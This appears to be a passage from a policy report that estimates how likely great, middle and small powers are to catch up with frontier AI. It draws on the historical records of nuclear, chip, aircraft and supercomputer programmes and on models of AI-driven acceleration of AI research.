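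If they are right, outsiders would end AI programmes more often than they have in most other technologies. Outsiders ended two of the nine finished nuclear projects that began after 1970. Of the 38 finished programmes that chased a moving frontier, they ended only one, Indonesia's airliner, through loan conditions. If outsiders ended AI programmes at the nuclear rate, a great power's chance of catching up would fall from 26% to about 20%.

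That adjustment is probably too large for a great power. Outsiders ended the nuclear projects of Iraq and Syria, which couldn't retaliate effectively. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't attack, and China tested its bomb in 1964. A middle power without nuclear weapons would have more reason to worry about outside interference.

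Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, and that private firms do most AI development. They also point out that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

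Hatz thinks the analogy is useful despite these differences. It gives scholars a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, and past failures can serve as warnings. For instance, in the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because the plan seemed likely to lock in the American lead. The nuclear record also makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

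Unlike those uses, borrowing a success rate requires the two technologies to be alike. The nuclear rate of 33% measures how often states reached a fixed goal. It might apply to a government that wants an AI system with one specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a given kind of network, because that ability stays equally hard to reach as the leaders advance. It is a poor guide to how often states will match the best models, because those models keep improving.

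### AI as a general-purpose technology

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which technologies deserve a government's attention, and give three reasons why firms or armed services alone may neglect one:

- Early leaders are hard to catch, as with aircraft engines and stealth fighters.
- The benefits spread through the whole economy, as they did with electricity and railways.
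- A foreign supplier could cut off something essential, such as chips.

All three apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe consider the second the most important. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to need many complementary inventions.

Their first reason fits the tallies for engines and fighters, where only one of four finished engine programmes and none of six finished fighter programmes drew level with the leaders. Supercomputers fit less well. Ding and Dafoe describe them as another field in which experience with one generation helps a firm build the next, yet three of seven programmes reached the top. Part of the explanation is that the two authors were discussing sales, which the supercomputer tally doesn't measure, and American firms did dominate most markets in the early 1990s.

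The second reason concerns the value of catching up more than its likelihood. If most of the gains from AI come from using it well across the economy, a country can get many of them by buying or downloading a model. It would then give up much less by staying behind in AI than by going without a nuclear deterrent it thought it needed.

### Whether governments can run a frontier programme

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that the institutions that help a country catch up hold it back afterwards. He says central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at inventing what comes next. Planners in Moscow controlled the Soviet chip centre at Zelenograd, while engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once. Japan did well at refining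 Western products, and about two thirds of its industrial research went into better production processes. It fell behind when software and the internet became more important than hardware.

The tallies partly support this. Of the 33 finished programmes that chased a moving frontier and weren't deliberately stopped, 28 produced something that worked, but only nine caught up with the leader. Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose design was fixed for a decade, also fits well.

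However, several of the nine successes, including Japan's memory chip project, Taiwan's chip industry, Airbus and China's TaihuLight, depended heavily on central coordination. In each case the next step, such as printing smaller transistors, was fairly clear. State programmes can apparently catch up when the frontier advances in a predictable direction, but they do worse when nobody knows which direction to take.

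Frey's argument applies to AI only if progress depends more on unpredictable discoveries than on larger models and more computing power. Part of his evidence for this is out of date. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored about 5% on the ARC test of reasoning. By July 2026, the foundation that runs the test had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the test's first version. Frey's broader point could still be correct, because developers improved their methods as well as their computing power in that time.

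*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) discusses the same uncertainty. It argues that money speeds up research only once scientists have divided the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. In 1932, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. By 1942, the steps were clear enough for the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative came too early for machine intelligence, on which it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993.

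Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan and Apollo projects combined. Levin and Maas were therefore wrong to expect that only a few of the richest states could afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $80 billion a year. Even if money can now buy progress in AI, a government can no longer count on outspending private firms.

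### AI that speeds up AI research

Better computers have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the research. AI may be the first of these technologies to do most of the work of improving itself. If it does, the rates at which states caught up in the past could be badly wrong for AI.

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. They cite Anthropic's own measurement that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Also by Anthropic's own measurement, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

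Whether progress would keep accelerating after AI research is fully automated depends on how fast better AI adds to the research workforce and how fast further improvements become harder to find. Economists compare these two rates with a number called r, and progress speeds up if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about 18 months.

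Other constraints could dampen the acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also cites limits on computing power, but considers at least some speed-up plausible.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI progress is to accelerating without any growth in staff or training computers. In their model, this happens if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, this means each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the effect is growing.

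The 9% is compatible with the estimates of r because it describes research that people still direct, while r describes what would happen after AI had taken over the research completely. Both estimates rest on little data. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), called its calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that feedback can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate.

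#### What acceleration would do to a follower

Acceleration would probably lower a follower's chance of catching up, because computing power would increasingly replace researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one frontier company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A rival with a sixteenth of the computing power, roughly what China's top companies have, could run only a sixteenth as many. Training more engineers, which helped China make up the difference in other fields, wouldn't be enough to do so here.

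The economist Li Gan has modelled such a race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways, through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + d × gap

Here d is the share of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month, about 10.6%. In the model fitted to these assumptions, 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace at the same level of capability.

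In the model, if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to make up its six-month lag, because catching up slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn from the leader. If the leader kept going, the follower would find it very hard to overtake. The leader normally uses half of its computing power for capability research, but it could stay ahead using less than 1%. These figures are illustrative and don't measure any real country. The starting lag and the catch-up time come from a published scenario.

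The model also shows why a lag in months can be misleading. The leader takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, but covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A follower six months behind when the leader finishes would be less than halfway there. It would count as within a year of the leader, even though the leader's AI could do things far beyond the abilities of the follower's.

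Some effects would help followers. In Gan's model, knowledge spreads faster when the gap is wider, and Chan and colleagues say the spread of knowledge could help preserve a balance of power. But leaders can reduce this spread by keeping their best models to themselves. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader halted. So acceleration would hurt middle powers most, and would make a great power's chances depend even more on whether it can produce enough advanced chips.

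### What each reference class implies

The tallies for chips, airliners, fighters, engines, supercomputers and parity with Falcon 9 form one class of programmes that chased a moving frontier, with 38 finished cases. The next table compares this class with narrower ones and with the two fixed thresholds.

| Reference class | Finished programmes that succeeded | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | 10 of 16 (63%) | 61% |
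| Supercomputers | 3 of 7 (43%) | 44% |
| Nuclear weapons, begun since 1970 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 36% |
| Chips | 3 of 11 (27%) | 31% |
| All moving frontiers | 9 of 38 (24%) | 25% |
| All moving frontiers, begun after 1983 | 2 of 17 (12%) | 16% |
| Chips, begun after 1983 | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| Fighters | 0 of 6 | 13% |

Judged by the record of first satellites, a new AI programme would have about five times the chance of success that the later chip programmes suggest. The satellite rate is easy to dismiss because it measures how often states reached a fixed threshold.

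It is harder to decide how much weight to give the later programmes. Seven of the 21 programmes that began by 1983 caught up, compared with two of the 17 that began afterwards. If start dates made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 12% of the time, and the 1983 cut-off was chosen after seeing the chip results. Another eleven later programmes, including China's chips and its airliner, have no outcome yet, so the later rate may rise. But both later successes were Chinese supercomputers, so no programme in these tallies that began after 1983 has caught up in a market where it had to win customers.

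### Estimates for three kinds of state

The chance of success is the product of three others:

chance of persisting × chance of passing the threshold, if it persists × chance of drawing level and staying there, if it passes

Governments chose to stop five of the 38 programmes and continued the other 33 (87%). Of those, 28 (85%) passed the threshold, and nine of the 28 (32%) drew level. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall rate of 24%, or nine of the 38.

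A programme that its government stopped counts only in the first step, so GlobalFoundries doesn't appear in the second or third, even though it made working chips before Abu Dhabi gave up the race. Multiplying the 24% by the 87% would count the abandoned programmes twice and give 21%.

Different kinds of state caught up at surprisingly similar rates. Great powers succeeded in two of eight programmes, rich middle powers in four of 16, and smaller or poorer states in three of 14, with each state classed by its position when its programme began. The smaller or poorer states did this well mainly because of South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. All three started by 1983, bought or licensed American or European technology, and aimed at one part of a market, such as memory chips or regional jets. A state that wants the best general-purpose AI model can't choose an easier part of the market.

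The inputs for AI therefore have to differ more than the overall rates do. These inputs are the report's own and come from the tallies where possible.

| | Great power with its own chip industry | Rich middle power | Small or poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Passes the threshold, if it persists | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Draws level and stays there, if it passes | 30% | 10% | 2% |
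| **Chance of drawing level** | **26%** | **8%** | **1.4%** |
| Chance of drawing level within ten years | 12% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Chance of staying within a year of the leader | 74% | 26% | 7% |

The rates for persisting are the shares of programmes that each kind of state didn't stop. They may be too high for AI, where costs rise much faster. The great power's rate for passing the threshold is 100% because China, the only current challenger with its own chip industry, has already passed it. The middle power's rate is 90%, which comes from applying the rule of succession to the eight AI programmes, all of which passed. The small state's rate is 83%, the share of small states' programmes in the older technologies that passed, excluding those stopped voluntarily.

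The great power's 30% for the last step is close to the rates for all moving frontiers (32%) and for chips (30%), and to the great powers' own record (two in seven). The middle power's 10% comes from eight programmes outside the great powers that began after 1983, persisted and passed the threshold. None drew level, and with zero successes in eight, the rule of succession gives a chance of one in ten. The small state's 2% is a judgement, since no small or poor state has matched the leaders in a field where costs double every year.

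#### How much the estimates change

The great power's 26% depends heavily on which past cases are used for the last step. Using the later chip programmes would lower it to 13%, and using the supercomputer record would raise it to 38%. The middle power's 8% would rise to 24% if the estimate used the whole record for chips instead of the later failures. That would be reasonable for a country that could start from as strong a position as South Korea did in 1983, when foreign firms were willing to sell it their designs.

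Time matters about as much. The nine successful programmes took between four and 42 years, with a median of 12. Two succeeded within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Applying those shares to the great power's overall chance of catching up gives 6% within five years, 12% within ten and 18% within twenty. These estimates may be too low for AI, which goes through many more generations in a decade than aircraft do. xAI also reached first place in just over two years, though it had advantages in hiring and funding that few governments have.

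The estimates depend most on how success is defined. China's best models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, so a great power has a good chance of staying within a year of the leader. For a great power that persists, the table uses an assumed 85%, which allows for tighter export controls and for leaders that stop releasing their best models. The assumption for a middle power is one in three, because two of the six later chip programmes, Western Europe's and GlobalFoundries, got close to the leaders for a few years, though neither stayed there. The 10% for a small state is also a judgement.

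Most of these numbers would be lower if AI began to accelerate its own development. Suppose there is a one in three chance that this happens before a great power has caught up, and that it would cut that power's chance of catching up to a fifth of what it was. The power's overall chance would then fall from 26% to 19%. If acceleration were nearly certain, the overall chance would be close to 5%.

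### The value of the option a state gives up

Suppose a rich middle power considers signing an agreement not to build frontier AI. It says that drawing level with the leaders would be worth $200 billion to it. Its programme would cost $12 billion, about as much as South Korea plans to raise from public and private sources. The negotiator assumes that the state would persist, so its chance is 90% × 10%, or 9%:

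9% × $200 billion − $12 billion = $6 billion

By signing, the state gives up an option worth about $6 billion, or 3% of the value it claims. If it had to succeed within ten years, its chance of success would fall to 4% and the expected benefit to $8 billion. That is less than the programme would cost, so the state would save money by signing. For a great power with a 30% chance of success, the same prize and cost would make the option worth $48 billion.

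The $200 billion should include only what the state would gain from having its own leading model rather than buying or downloading one. Guaranteed access to foreign models could therefore make an agreement much cheaper to reach. But a state that came within a year of the leader without catching up might still get some of the value, which the sum leaves out.

The calculation also assumes that the leaders keep advancing. If they agreed to pause as well, a follower could reach the frontier much more easily. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just stopped, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years into the pause, because both sides' computing power keeps growing. A promise not to build frontier AI is therefore worth more during a pause than during a race, and other countries would have more reason to check that the state was keeping it.
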